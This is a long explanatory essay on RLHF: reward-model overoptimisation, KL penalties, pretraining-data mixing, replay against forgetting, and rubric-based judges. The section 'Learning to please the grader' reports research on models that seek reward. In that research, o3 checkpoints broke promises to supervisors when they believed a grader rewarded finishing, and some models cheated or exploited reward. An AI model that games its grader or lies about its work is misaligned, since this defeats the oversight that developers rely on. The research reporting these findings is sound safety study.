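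This confirms that the data limits how much optimisation a reward model can support, and shows that the limit rises very slowly. In principle, developers could also use it to decide how far to optimise, since K should grow in line with log(pM). But Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They did not train a policy or use human judgments. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL budget set for one method does not apply to the other.

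Other researchers have tried to make the score itself more conservative, for example by training several reward models and giving less credit to responses that the models score differently. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles reduce the harm, though according to the title of one 2023 paper they list, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They also cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

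### What the KL penalty can do, and what the pretraining mix cannot

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. When they varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty made it settle closer. In the table above, the right penalty could hold the policy at a divergence of 55, but the gold score there would still be no higher than 0.74. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

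A KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model without correcting its faults. Setting the penalty well requires some idea of where response quality peaks. The reward model's score can't show this, so someone has to judge the responses by another standard.

The pretraining mix protects even less against the reward model's errors, because its gradient contains no information about which response to a prompt is better. Suppose the reward model overrates answers that begin by praising the user's question. A policy can learn to begin every answer that way and still predict the next word of an encyclopedia article as well as before, so the pretraining gradient does not counteract the reward for doing it.

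Mixed-in pretraining text counteracts a bad reward only when the rewarded behaviour also makes the policy worse at predicting that text. This might happen with gross failures, such as when Huang and colleagues' policy ran words together in its summaries. It is much less likely with faults that depend on the policy distinguishing user prompts from other text. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes, even though the finished models were trained with pretraining text mixed in.

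### Learning to please the grader

The policies Gao and colleagues trained exploited errors in the reward model without needing any notion that it existed. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. By 2026, some models in training were writing, while working on tasks, about their graders, the programs or models that score their output.

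In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. A model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped may have learned a narrow trick without reasoning about rewards. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly well while its grader rewards what the developer wants, and its behaviour then gives no sign that it is seeking reward.

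To separate the two motives, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI changed what models believed by finetuning them on synthetic articles, papers and textbook passages that presented an invented fact as true. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards a certain way of writing code while users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy wrote code that way and subtracted the second rate from the first to get the "grader gap". Rates of 80% and 20%, for example, would give a gap of 60 percentage points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and users would have a gap near zero, whatever its usual style.

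Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. Contrasting graders' preferences with users' also helps rule out other explanations. A model taught only that graders like a certain style might adopt it because it assumed users liked it too, or because it had just read so much about it.

The researchers applied the method to several saved versions (checkpoints) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, with no grader involved, the gaps changed comparatively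 little. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

They found a more worrying effect with honesty. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without that tool. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

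| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that honesty would be rewarded. It then almost always kept its word, even though the documents said that leadership wanted the task done. A second evaluation, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

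The method also detected differences that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward. That version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had picked up cheating less strongly. The researchers also trained three models to defer to the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model deferred to.

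All the o3 checkpoints came from a single run and had no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They are still good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as a side effect. They also make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, since a model that is honest because it thinks a grader rewards honesty may stop being honest when it believes no grader is present.

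Training a model in more varied situations, where a misleading cue stops working, is the usual way to stop it relying on that cue, but this may not help with reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a forum post built on a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, enough variety lets it dominate by the end. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

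As the number of environments grows, a trick that works in only one of them has fewer chances to be useful. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates, spread evenly across its environments. The trick gets about 100 chances with 10 environments, but only one with 1,000. Working out what the grader wants can help in all 1,000 updates in either case, so variety favours it over such tricks. Variety also favours other general strategies, including doing what the developer intended, and doesn't by itself determine which general strategy the model learns. The prediction matters for current practice because, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning for agents now uses around a million environments.

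### Checking answers instead of predicting preferences

Verifiable rewards remove the learned score. A test suite gives the same result for the same program however far the policy has moved from its starting point, so the reward can't become less accurate on unfamiliar text, as a reward model's score can. This is a strong reason to use verifiable rewards wherever a reliable check exists, and it helps explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can run for so long.

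The check can still be a poor measure of what the developer wants. A program may pass weak tests and fail in use, and a comparison of final answers gives full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Verifiable rewards also don't prevent reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues' synthetic documents described graders for verifiable rewards, and the o3 checkpoints learned to side with those graders.

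Developers still use learned judgments alongside verifiable rewards. Lambert lists supervised finetuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as three parts of the current training process. For preference training, developers may use a reward model or a language model acting as a judge to score new responses over many rounds.

### Models that judge by written criteria

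A language model can judge a response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. People can read and change a rubric, whereas a reward model's standards are hidden in its parameters. The judge can also be the model being trained, as in the system described in Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025).

Kimi K2 first learned to judge responses during supervised finetuning, from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it generated several responses to each open-ended prompt and compared them in pairs. Some of its criteria covered general values, such as clarity and relevance. Others targeted known tricks for getting a better rating, such as opening with praise for the user. Human staff wrote further criteria for particular kinds of request.

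A fixed critic would have the same problem as a fixed reward model, because training would move the policy away from the responses the critic could judge well. Moonshot therefore kept updating the critic during training, using the policy's latest responses to tasks with verifiable rewards. A program can check those responses, so the corrections don't depend on the critic's own judgment. Moonshot hoped that better judgment on these tasks would carry over to tasks a program can't check. This is plausible for factual accuracy and sound reasoning, but it is less obvious why learning which program passes its tests would help the critic decide which of two condolence letters is kinder.

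Moonshot acknowledged that the rubrics might also favour confident, assertive answers, even to ambiguous questions, because they discouraged qualifications. This is the opposite of InstructGPT's hedging. Writing the criteria down did not prevent this bias but made it easier to see.

A model that judges itself with no criteria and no outside correction can drift. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on rewards from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers. The 60 runs produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, others wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one learned to announce that its answer was "complete and well-structured" and deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and such a small model is a weak judge, so the results are weak evidence of how well a large model with a good rubric would do.

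It also matters whether a judge scores outputs separately or compares them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They began by scoring each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by whether it identified a behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to exploit both rewards, producing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit, though the researchers still had to include targets with nothing planted to keep false alarms rare. The advantage of comparison supports the original choice to ask labellers which response is better, even when the labeller is a machine.

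Learned preferences are still needed for qualities that people care about but no program can check, such as the tone of a letter, the usefulness of advice, how much detail a summary needs and when a refusal is warranted. Code has such qualities too, since two programs can pass the same tests while one is much easier to read. Rubrics can make some of these judgments more explicit, and a program can check some criteria, such as a word limit. But someone must still choose the criteria and decide which matter most when they conflict, and the judge must already have learned what a clear or kind answer looks like. Kimi K2's critic learned this partly from preference data, before reinforcement learning began.

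## Why did mixing in pretraining data work when a stronger KL penalty did not?

The KL penalty and the pretraining mix both limit how much the policy changes during reinforcement learning, but the penalty takes far fewer resources because it needs no extra text. OpenAI therefore tried to prevent the losses on academic tests with a stronger penalty alone. This failed, probably because the penalty measures change only in the policy's responses to training prompts, while most of the academic tests use other kinds of text. Reports over the next year and a half from Anthropic, Alibaba and a group at Fudan University only partly supported OpenAI's findings.

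### Turning up each term separately

Ouyang and colleagues varied γ and β separately in training runs with their 1.3-billion-parameter model. They tested the resulting models on SQuADv2 and DROP, two reading tests on which PPO alone had lowered scores. They also tracked validation reward, the reward model's average score for responses to held-out prompts.

With γ at 20 or more, the policy regained what it had lost on both tests. Validation reward fell as γ rose, but only slightly at values high enough to repair the scores. The two tests differed in how sensitive they were to γ, but 27.8 seemed to work well at every model size. Labellers' ratings of the responses hardly depended on the exact value of γ, so the small loss of reward did not noticeably affect how people judged the responses.

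In the other series of runs, they set γ to zero and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and validation reward dropped sharply.

A β of 2.0 is a very strong penalty. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, the best policy chooses the better one only 62% of the time with β at 2.0, but practically every time with β at 0.02. The strongest penalty therefore prevented much of the learning that reinforcement learning was meant to produce, and it still did not keep the reading scores from falling.

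Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when the KL penalty kept the policy close to GPT-3 itself instead of the supervised model, which is the usual reference. The choice of reference could have mattered because, if the supervised model had already lost some ability, staying close to it could not bring that ability back.

The researchers used SQuADv2 and DROP to compare values of γ, so the recovery on those two benchmarks may look slightly better than it would on benchmarks chosen afterwards. But the finished 175-billion-parameter model also recovered most of the performance it had lost on translation, so the choice of benchmarks does not explain the whole effect.

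### What each term measures

The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the policy's responses to customers' prompts. It doesn't cover encyclopedia articles, French sentences or passages followed by questions unless customers send them.

Customers rarely asked the model to do reading comprehension or translation. When labellers sorted the customer prompts in the reward model's data by type, 45.6% were requests to generate text, 2.6% were questions about a supplied text, and 1.9% were requests to extract information from one. If the prompts for reinforcement learning had the same mix, a batch of 512 contained about 13 questions about a supplied text. Few prompts were in languages other than English. A policy could therefore become much worse at reading comprehension or translation while adding very little to its average KL penalty.

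Reinforcement learning can cause such losses because the model uses the same parameters for all text. An update that improves answers to customers also changes the probabilities the model gives to other text. The reward and the KL penalty oppose that change only if it shows up in responses to training prompts. The pretraining gradient does oppose it, because that gradient comes from a broad sample of other text.

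The KL penalty is also measured on the policy's own responses, while the pretraining loss is measured on text that people wrote. Responses the policy has stopped producing therefore drop out of the KL average. Suppose the reference model has ten equally likely ways to answer a prompt and the policy keeps only one. The divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3, so losing the other nine lowers the reward by less than 0.05 with OpenAI's KL coefficient. The pretraining loss rises whenever the policy gets worse at predicting a token in the human text. If the policy's probability for the true next token falls from 0.2 to 0.002, the loss on that token rises by 4.6.

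### A toy model with two parameters

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates how the side effect arises. Its behaviour on training prompts depends on a + b, and its behaviour on other text depends only on b. Both parameters start at 0, which is the ideal value of b for other text. The reward is −(a + b − 2)², so it starts at −4 and reaches its maximum of 0 when a + b = 2.

With no penalty, training raises a and b by the same amount at every step, because the reward depends only on their sum. It stops at a = b = 1, where the reward is highest, but behaviour on other text has moved from 0 to 1. Maximising the reward did not require this change, since a = 2 and b = 0 would give the same reward.

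We can model the KL penalty by subtracting k(a + b)². This penalty also depends only on the sum, so a and b still move together, and training ends with both at 1/(1 + k). A larger k reduces b, but it reduces a equally, which lowers the reward.

A penalty of kb², which stands in for the pretraining mix, acts only on b. At first b rises along with a, but the penalty then pushes b back down while the reward keeps raising a to compensate. Training ends at a = 2 and b = 0, with the full reward.

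| Training | a | b | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Reward only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty on a + b, k = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Penalty on a + b, k = 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −3.24 |
| Penalty on b, any k above 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The weight k still matters in the last case if training is short. With small steps and k = 1, b climbs to about 0.55 before it starts to fall, while with k = 9 it climbs only to about 0.16. Ending a run early would therefore leave more damage under the weaker penalty. This may be part of why OpenAI needed a γ of at least 20.

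The toy also suggests why using GPT-3 as the reference did not help. Suppose supervised finetuning, with its 10% of pretraining text, had brought the model to a = 1 and b = 0. GPT-3 has a = 0 and b = 0, so a very strong penalty pulls a + b back to 0. It lowers both parameters equally, leaving the model at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The model behaves like GPT-3 on the training prompts again, but on other text it is further from GPT-3 than before.

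### Where the toy is too simple

In the toy model, a strong enough penalty on a + b protects other text if the developer is willing to give up the reward. OpenAI increased its penalty a hundredfold and still did not protect other text. A plausible explanation for this failure at high β is that real training is noisy, unlike the toy model, because it estimates each gradient from 64 sampled responses. Errors in those estimates also move the parameters, and the optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps so that even small gradients can cause sizeable changes. The KL penalty does little to reverse such a change if it barely affects responses to the training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

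A real model also has no parameter that, like a, affects only training prompts. Raising the reward will sometimes make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and a developer then has to trade one against the other. OpenAI saw this trade-off when the mix lowered validation reward and made the models less truthful on TruthfulQA. Longer training repairs b completely in the toy model, but in OpenAI's double-length runs the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP drifted down despite the mix. The extra episodes did not improve the 1.3-billion-parameter model in other ways either, so it made sense to stop at 256,000.

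Finally, the toy sharply separates prompts from other text, but test questions can resemble either. A question that begins with several worked examples looks much like a document, while a bare question looks more like a customer's request, where the reward has more influence. The scores of the smaller finished models fit this. On SQuADv2 with worked examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 after PPO and 58.3 after PPO with the mix, close to GPT-3's 58.9. Without examples, the mix barely changed the score, from 45.4 to 45.5, compared with 52.0 for GPT-3. The 6-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

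This explanation does not account for every result. At 175 billion parameters, mixing in pretraining data recovered most of the drop in SQuADv2 performance even without examples in the prompt. At the smallest size, it recovered about half the drop in translation performance without examples. But a developer who used the mix on a small model and tested it only with examples in the prompt could have missed a drop that users would notice.

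### Why the mix needs so much text, and why the penalty stays

The pretraining gradient preserves the policy's ability to predict other text only if the sample of that text is large enough. When OpenAI used 4 pretraining examples per episode instead of 8, the policy often got worse at predicting the pretraining text, even though γ and the average pull towards that text stayed the same. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so going from 4 to 8 removes about 29% of the noise and going from 4 to 32 removes about 65%. However, even 8 examples doubled the training time.

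Mixing in pretraining data also seems to have made optimizing the reward more stable, since runs with it were less sensitive to the learning rate. The pretraining gradient consistently favours coherent text, so it may counteract a bad policy update before the damage builds up, though the researchers did not investigate the cause.

The policy still needed the KL penalty when pretraining data was mixed in. Labellers gave poor ratings to policies trained with the penalty's coefficient, β, at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Without the penalty, the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, and the pretraining text does little to prevent this. A very high β keeps the policy from learning what labellers prefer.

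### Large models that did without the mix

Anthropic's results from April 2022 seem to contradict OpenAI's. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, trained without any pretraining text in the reinforcement learning. The KL penalty was also very weak, with a weight of 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 off the reward, and the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

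Reinforcement learning doesn't always damage a model's other abilities, even without mixed-in data to protect them. The small models did get worse, and the researchers call their alignment taxes "severe". But the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on average across seven tests of knowledge, common sense and word prediction when the prompts had no worked examples, and did about as well as before when they had some. The exception was TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, on which the large models did not improve.

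Programming followed the same pattern. The researchers started with models already finetuned on Python code and trained them on their usual human feedback, which contained very little code. On HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, small models generally got worse and large ones improved. The 52-billion-parameter model improved even with up to 100 attempts per problem.

The large models probably made these gains because training had made them more likely to do what a prompt without examples asked, not necessarily because they had become more capable. When the researchers put a couple of code examples in the prompt of a model without human feedback, it did slightly better on HumanEval than the model trained with human feedback. The lack of any gain when prompts contained worked examples also fits this explanation. Still, at these sizes the tests showed almost no alignment tax for a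 pretraining mix to repair.

### Two later teams that kept the mix

In 2023 Alibaba published its first Qwen models, which had up to 14 billion parameters. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 0.04 and an added pretraining gradient. It confirms two of OpenAI's practical findings. The mix needed far more pretraining data than PPO data to be effective, and its coefficient had to be moderate, because a very large one kept the policy from learning what the reward model scored highly and a very small one barely reduced the alignment tax.

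Unlike OpenAI, they found that the KL penalty, used with their reward model, was enough to prevent losses on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Only code and mathematics needed more protection. OpenAI had seen some of its largest losses in reading comprehension, and even a hundredfold increase in the penalty had not fixed them. Their report gives no figures for these findings, so readers can't tell how large the remaining losses were or how closely the team looked for them.

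Code and mathematics may be harder to protect because a single wrong token can ruin an answer. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999. It writes the whole solution correctly about 90% of the time. If that probability falls to 0.995, the success rate drops to about 61%. Yet the divergence over the whole response is only about 0.4, and at Qwen's setting the penalty for this lowers the reward by about 0.016. If the reward model gives another way of writing a slightly higher score, the gain could easily outweigh that penalty. So the penalty may fail to protect such tasks even when the training prompts include them. Bai and colleagues did not offer or test this explanation.

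Zheng and colleagues also kept the pretraining term in PPO-max, the version of PPO they recommended in 2023. Unlike Anthropic, they found the KL penalty critical for stable training. With its weight set to 0.05, human feedback clearly improved the responses while the divergence from the original policy stayed close to zero.

Their Chinese model nevertheless scored lower after PPO on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. The drop was smaller when training included pretraining data. This fits the account of OpenAI's results, which predicts that a policy can barely change on its training prompts and still get worse at exam questions. But the divergence measurements came from experiments on a subset of the data, so they may not describe the model tested on C-Eval. The comparison is also unclear because the paper lists the pretraining term as part of PPO-max but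 reports PPO-max and PPO with the mix as separate models.

The KL weights in these papers are not directly comparable, because a penalty's strength depends on the scale of the rewards. The Qwen and PPO-max teams normalised their rewards, while Anthropic used raw scores. Anthropic's weight of 0.001 was probably weak on any scale, since the penalty reduced the reward very little, but the Qwen team's 0.04 was not necessarily twice as strong as OpenAI's 0.02.

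### Why the reports disagree

Much of the conflict between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results may come from their choice of tests. OpenAI's largest losses were in reading comprehension, translation and working out what a pronoun refers to. Anthropic tested none of these, so its large models might have lost as much on translation as OpenAI's did without anyone noticing. On HellaSwag, the only ability test both groups used, OpenAI's largest PPO model lost only about 3 points without pretraining data mixed in.

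OpenAI and Anthropic presented the HellaSwag questions differently. In each question, the model has to choose which of four endings best continues a passage. OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave each ending, which tests it as a predictor of text. Anthropic listed the options in the prompt, so the question looked more like a request to an assistant. Training on human feedback could easily help with such a request while making the model slightly worse at predicting text. Anthropic also notes that listing the options tends to help large models and hurt small ones, which can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models get larger.

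Anthropic also trained on more prompts, about 506,000, most of them written by a language model, while OpenAI used 31,000 and went through them about eight times. A wider range of prompts leaves less behaviour that the reward and the penalty don't measure. Another difference is that Anthropic skipped ordinary supervised finetuning on demonstrations, but this is a less convincing explanation, because OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter policy still scored higher than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP when its reinforcement learning began.

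Differences in tests explain less of the disagreement between OpenAI and Alibaba, since both tested reading comprehension. Alibaba had put instruction data into Qwen's pretraining, so the model may have needed to change less to become an assistant. Alibaba also trained the policy at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, less than half the lowest rate OpenAI reports trying. Smaller updates should cause fewer side effects, though the total change also depends on the number of updates. Either difference could have left an alignment tax small enough for an ordinary KL penalty to handle.

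Anthropic's researchers favoured model size as an explanation, citing earlier evidence that larger models forget less when they learn something new. Their own results fit this explanation, but the small models may have got worse partly because the reward model scored their responses inaccurately. Nearly all the comparisons involved responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was trained on little text like that of the small models. OpenAI's results do not fit a simple rule about size, since PPO without the mix hurt the largest model's performance the most on SQuADv2 with worked examples.

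OpenAI raised β only on its 1.3-billion-parameter model, which limits what the experiment can establish about the KL penalty. Anthropic warned that findings from small models can mislead when applied to large ones. The evidence for mixing in pretraining data is stronger, because OpenAI trained finished models with and without it at all three sizes. OpenAI did not test whether a penalty somewhat stronger than 0.02 would have protected the 175-billion-parameter model without lowering reward too much.

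## Which data should be mixed in, and how much?

OpenAI could mix GPT-3's pretraining text into reinforcement learning because it had assembled that text itself. Many developers start from a model that another company released without its data, so they need substitute text. Even a developer who has the original text may not want all of it, because web pages contain myths, insults and other things that alignment should teach a model not to repeat. Mixing in pretraining text lowered InstructGPT's score on TruthfulQA, possibly because of such content.

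"Replay" means mixing data like that of an earlier training stage into a later one, and "forgetting" means any loss of earlier abilities through later training. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured what replay does and how much of it a model needs. They used supervised training, so their numbers don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning.

### Public text in place of the original

When a model's pretraining data is unavailable, mixing in public web text instead can make forgetting worse. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, finetuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already followed instructions, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. They measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data,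 so they mixed in text from the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. Adding this text with the ordinary next-token loss made the model forget more than finetuning on Verilog alone.

The researchers suggest that the substitute text acted as a second new task. A model has little left to learn from its own pretraining text, so the gradient on that text mostly keeps the model from changing. OLMo's text comes from a different mixture of sources, so minimizing the next-token loss on it trains the model to adapt to that mixture.

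The researchers almost completely eliminated forgetting by changing the loss while keeping the same OLMo passages. They ran a frozen copy of the starting model on the passages and penalised the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the model in training. Suppose the frozen copy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the passage continues with the third. The next-token loss pushes the 0.1 upwards, while the KL penalty is zero as long as the model in training still gives the same three probabilities.

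The replay version differs from the KL penalty in OpenAI's recipe, which covers only the policy's own responses to training prompts. The replay version covers any text the developer supplies and weights each token by the frozen model's probability, so tokens that the trained model has stopped producing still count. Suppose the frozen model finds ten answers equally likely and the policy settles on one of them. The divergence in OpenAI's penalty never exceeds 2.3, while the replay version reaches 3.8 once that answer has a probability of 99% and keeps growing as the probabilities of the other nine approach zero.

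### The model's own samples

A language model can also generate its own replay text. Given only the token that marks the start of a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced the openings of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program, even though it had later been trained as an assistant. With the KL penalty, these samples prevented forgetting as well as the OLMo text.

On self-generated text, the KL penalty and the next-token loss are equivalent on average. Write π_ref for the frozen model and π for the model in training. Over passages x that the frozen model generates,

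KL = E[ log π_ref(x) ] − E[ log π(x) ]

Training cannot change the first term, and the second term, including its minus sign, is the next-token loss on the generated text. The two gradients are therefore equal on average, but the next-token gradient is noisier because it uses only one sampled token at each position, while the KL penalty uses the probabilities of all possible tokens. In one test, the researchers pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens and then finetuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty prevented forgetting best, with real or generated text, and the next-token loss was only slightly worse.

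Replay also lets a developer finetune faster. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models to the same loss on English, then finetuned them to a fixed loss on Spanish. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting, but the benefit shrank as the rate fell, and halving an already low rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach the Spanish target. With replay, models trained at a high rate reached the target quickly and forgot little English.

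Replay could not fully protect a model that had no capacity left for new information. The researchers pretrained one 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter. Any improvement in its Spanish then made its English worse, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. This could matter because some developers now pretrain small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. But most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog experiment used one above a billion.

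Self-generated text can still preserve bad habits, because the KL penalty preserves the frozen model's predictions whether they are good or bad. If the model tends to complete a sentence about health with a popular myth, replaying that sentence helps preserve the myth. To avoid this, a developer would have to filter the samples or generate them from a model without the habit.

### Demonstrations and hand-selected samples

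Some teams replace pretraining text with the demonstrations they already have from supervised finetuning. *Safe RLHF* did this, and Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* because they could not obtain the original data. They kept the usual name, PTX, for the added term, but it is the average of −log π(y|x) over demonstration prompts x and responses y. They gave it a coefficient of 16.

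Demonstrations contain fewer bad habits for the model to copy than web text does, but mixing them in protects different abilities. They are answers to requests, which the reward and the ordinary KL penalty already cover. They can keep the policy near good answers when the reward model's errors would push it away from them, but they should do much less to preserve translation or reading comprehension unless they include those tasks. In the two-parameter toy model, the demonstration term would act mostly on a + b, while the damage to other text was in b.

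In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit and colleagues compare a new system with *Safe RLHF*, which scores and penalises harm differently. On 200 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the new system gave 17 unsafe answers and *Safe RLHF* gave 86. Both systems computed the PTX term on demonstrations, so these results do not show how well demonstrations substitute for pretraining data.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, including mathematics, programming, safety and creative writing. Moonshot supplemented the reward objective with a PTX loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples. It wanted to keep the policy from forgetting valuable data and to reduce overfitting to the limited set of training tasks.

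The PTX loss may have mattered more in Kimi K2 than in InstructGPT, because it is the only part of Kimi K2's published objective that ties the policy to anything fixed. InstructGPT's KL penalty compared the policy with a frozen model throughout training. Kimi K2's penalty compares it with the previous policy, which generated the current batch of responses, so it limits each update but not the total change over a long run.

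The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* says the addition "substantially improves" generalisation across domains. Its description of the loss doesn't give scores with and without the addition, the coefficient or the dataset's size. The claim is plausible, but other developers can't tell from this description how large the benefit was or whether hand-selected data worked better than a random sample of pretraining text.

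Moonshot's report on a successor model, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the reinforcement learning objective without a PTX loss and does not mention one in that section. The objective still penalises only movement away from the previous policy. Moonshot may have dropped the PTX loss or simply left it out of the report. Some of the model's scores suggest that it forgot little during reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks, its score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in text, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Abilities that these tests don't measure, such as translation, could still have got worse.

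Selecting data by hand lets a developer leave out falsehoods and abuse, but it requires guessing which abilities are at risk, while a random sample of pretraining text does not. For a developer who has that text, filtering out the worst of it while keeping its breadth looks like a sensible compromise, though none of these studies compared the four sources.

### How much text prevents forgetting

The most systematic measurements come from Apple. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and finetuned them on 12 kinds of text, such as scientific papers, emails and computer code. They varied the amount of finetuning text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and made pretraining text 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mix. In each of the 1,500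 runs, they took the model at the point where its loss on held-out finetuning text was lowest, then measured its loss on pretraining text. This formula fitted the results:

L_after = L_before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct finetuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Models forget more when there is more finetuning data, because they train longer before reaching their best point. Larger models forget less. Replay has the same effect in the formula as making the model 1 + Bp times larger.

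For scientific papers from arXiv, the constants are A = 1523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. For the smallest model, finetuned on 3 million tokens with no replay, the middle term is about 0.31, and adding E gives a predicted rise in pretraining loss of 0.37. With 1% replay, the factor 1 + Bp is 6.44, so the model forgets as much as a model with 264 million parameters would with no replay. The middle term falls to 0.08 and the total rise to 0.14. The table gives the predicted rise for each replay percentage the researchers tested.

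| Share of pretraining text | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.5% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Bethune and colleagues recommend mixing in 1% pretraining data as a rule of thumb and say that this prevents forgetting. For the small model here, it would be more accurate to say that 1% greatly reduces forgetting, since it removes about three quarters of the middle term, while 5% removes over nine tenths. Replay cannot remove E, which the researchers attribute to finetuning at a higher learning rate than the one pretraining ended with. This undoes some of the benefit of having lowered the rate.

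The smallest useful share of pretraining data depends on the finetuning text. B was 9,135 for mathematics problems and 263 for legal documents. Mixing in 0.1% pretraining data therefore has the same effect as making the model ten times larger for the mathematics problems, but only 26% larger for the legal documents. Finetuning text that differed most from the pretraining data caused the most forgetting and benefited most from replay.

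A share of 1% can amount to very little text. In one run, the model had trained on only about 600,000 pretraining tokens by the time it performed best. But the text had to be varied. In long runs with a limited supply of pretraining tokens, the model trained on the same passages many times, began to memorise them and got worse at predicting other pretraining text.

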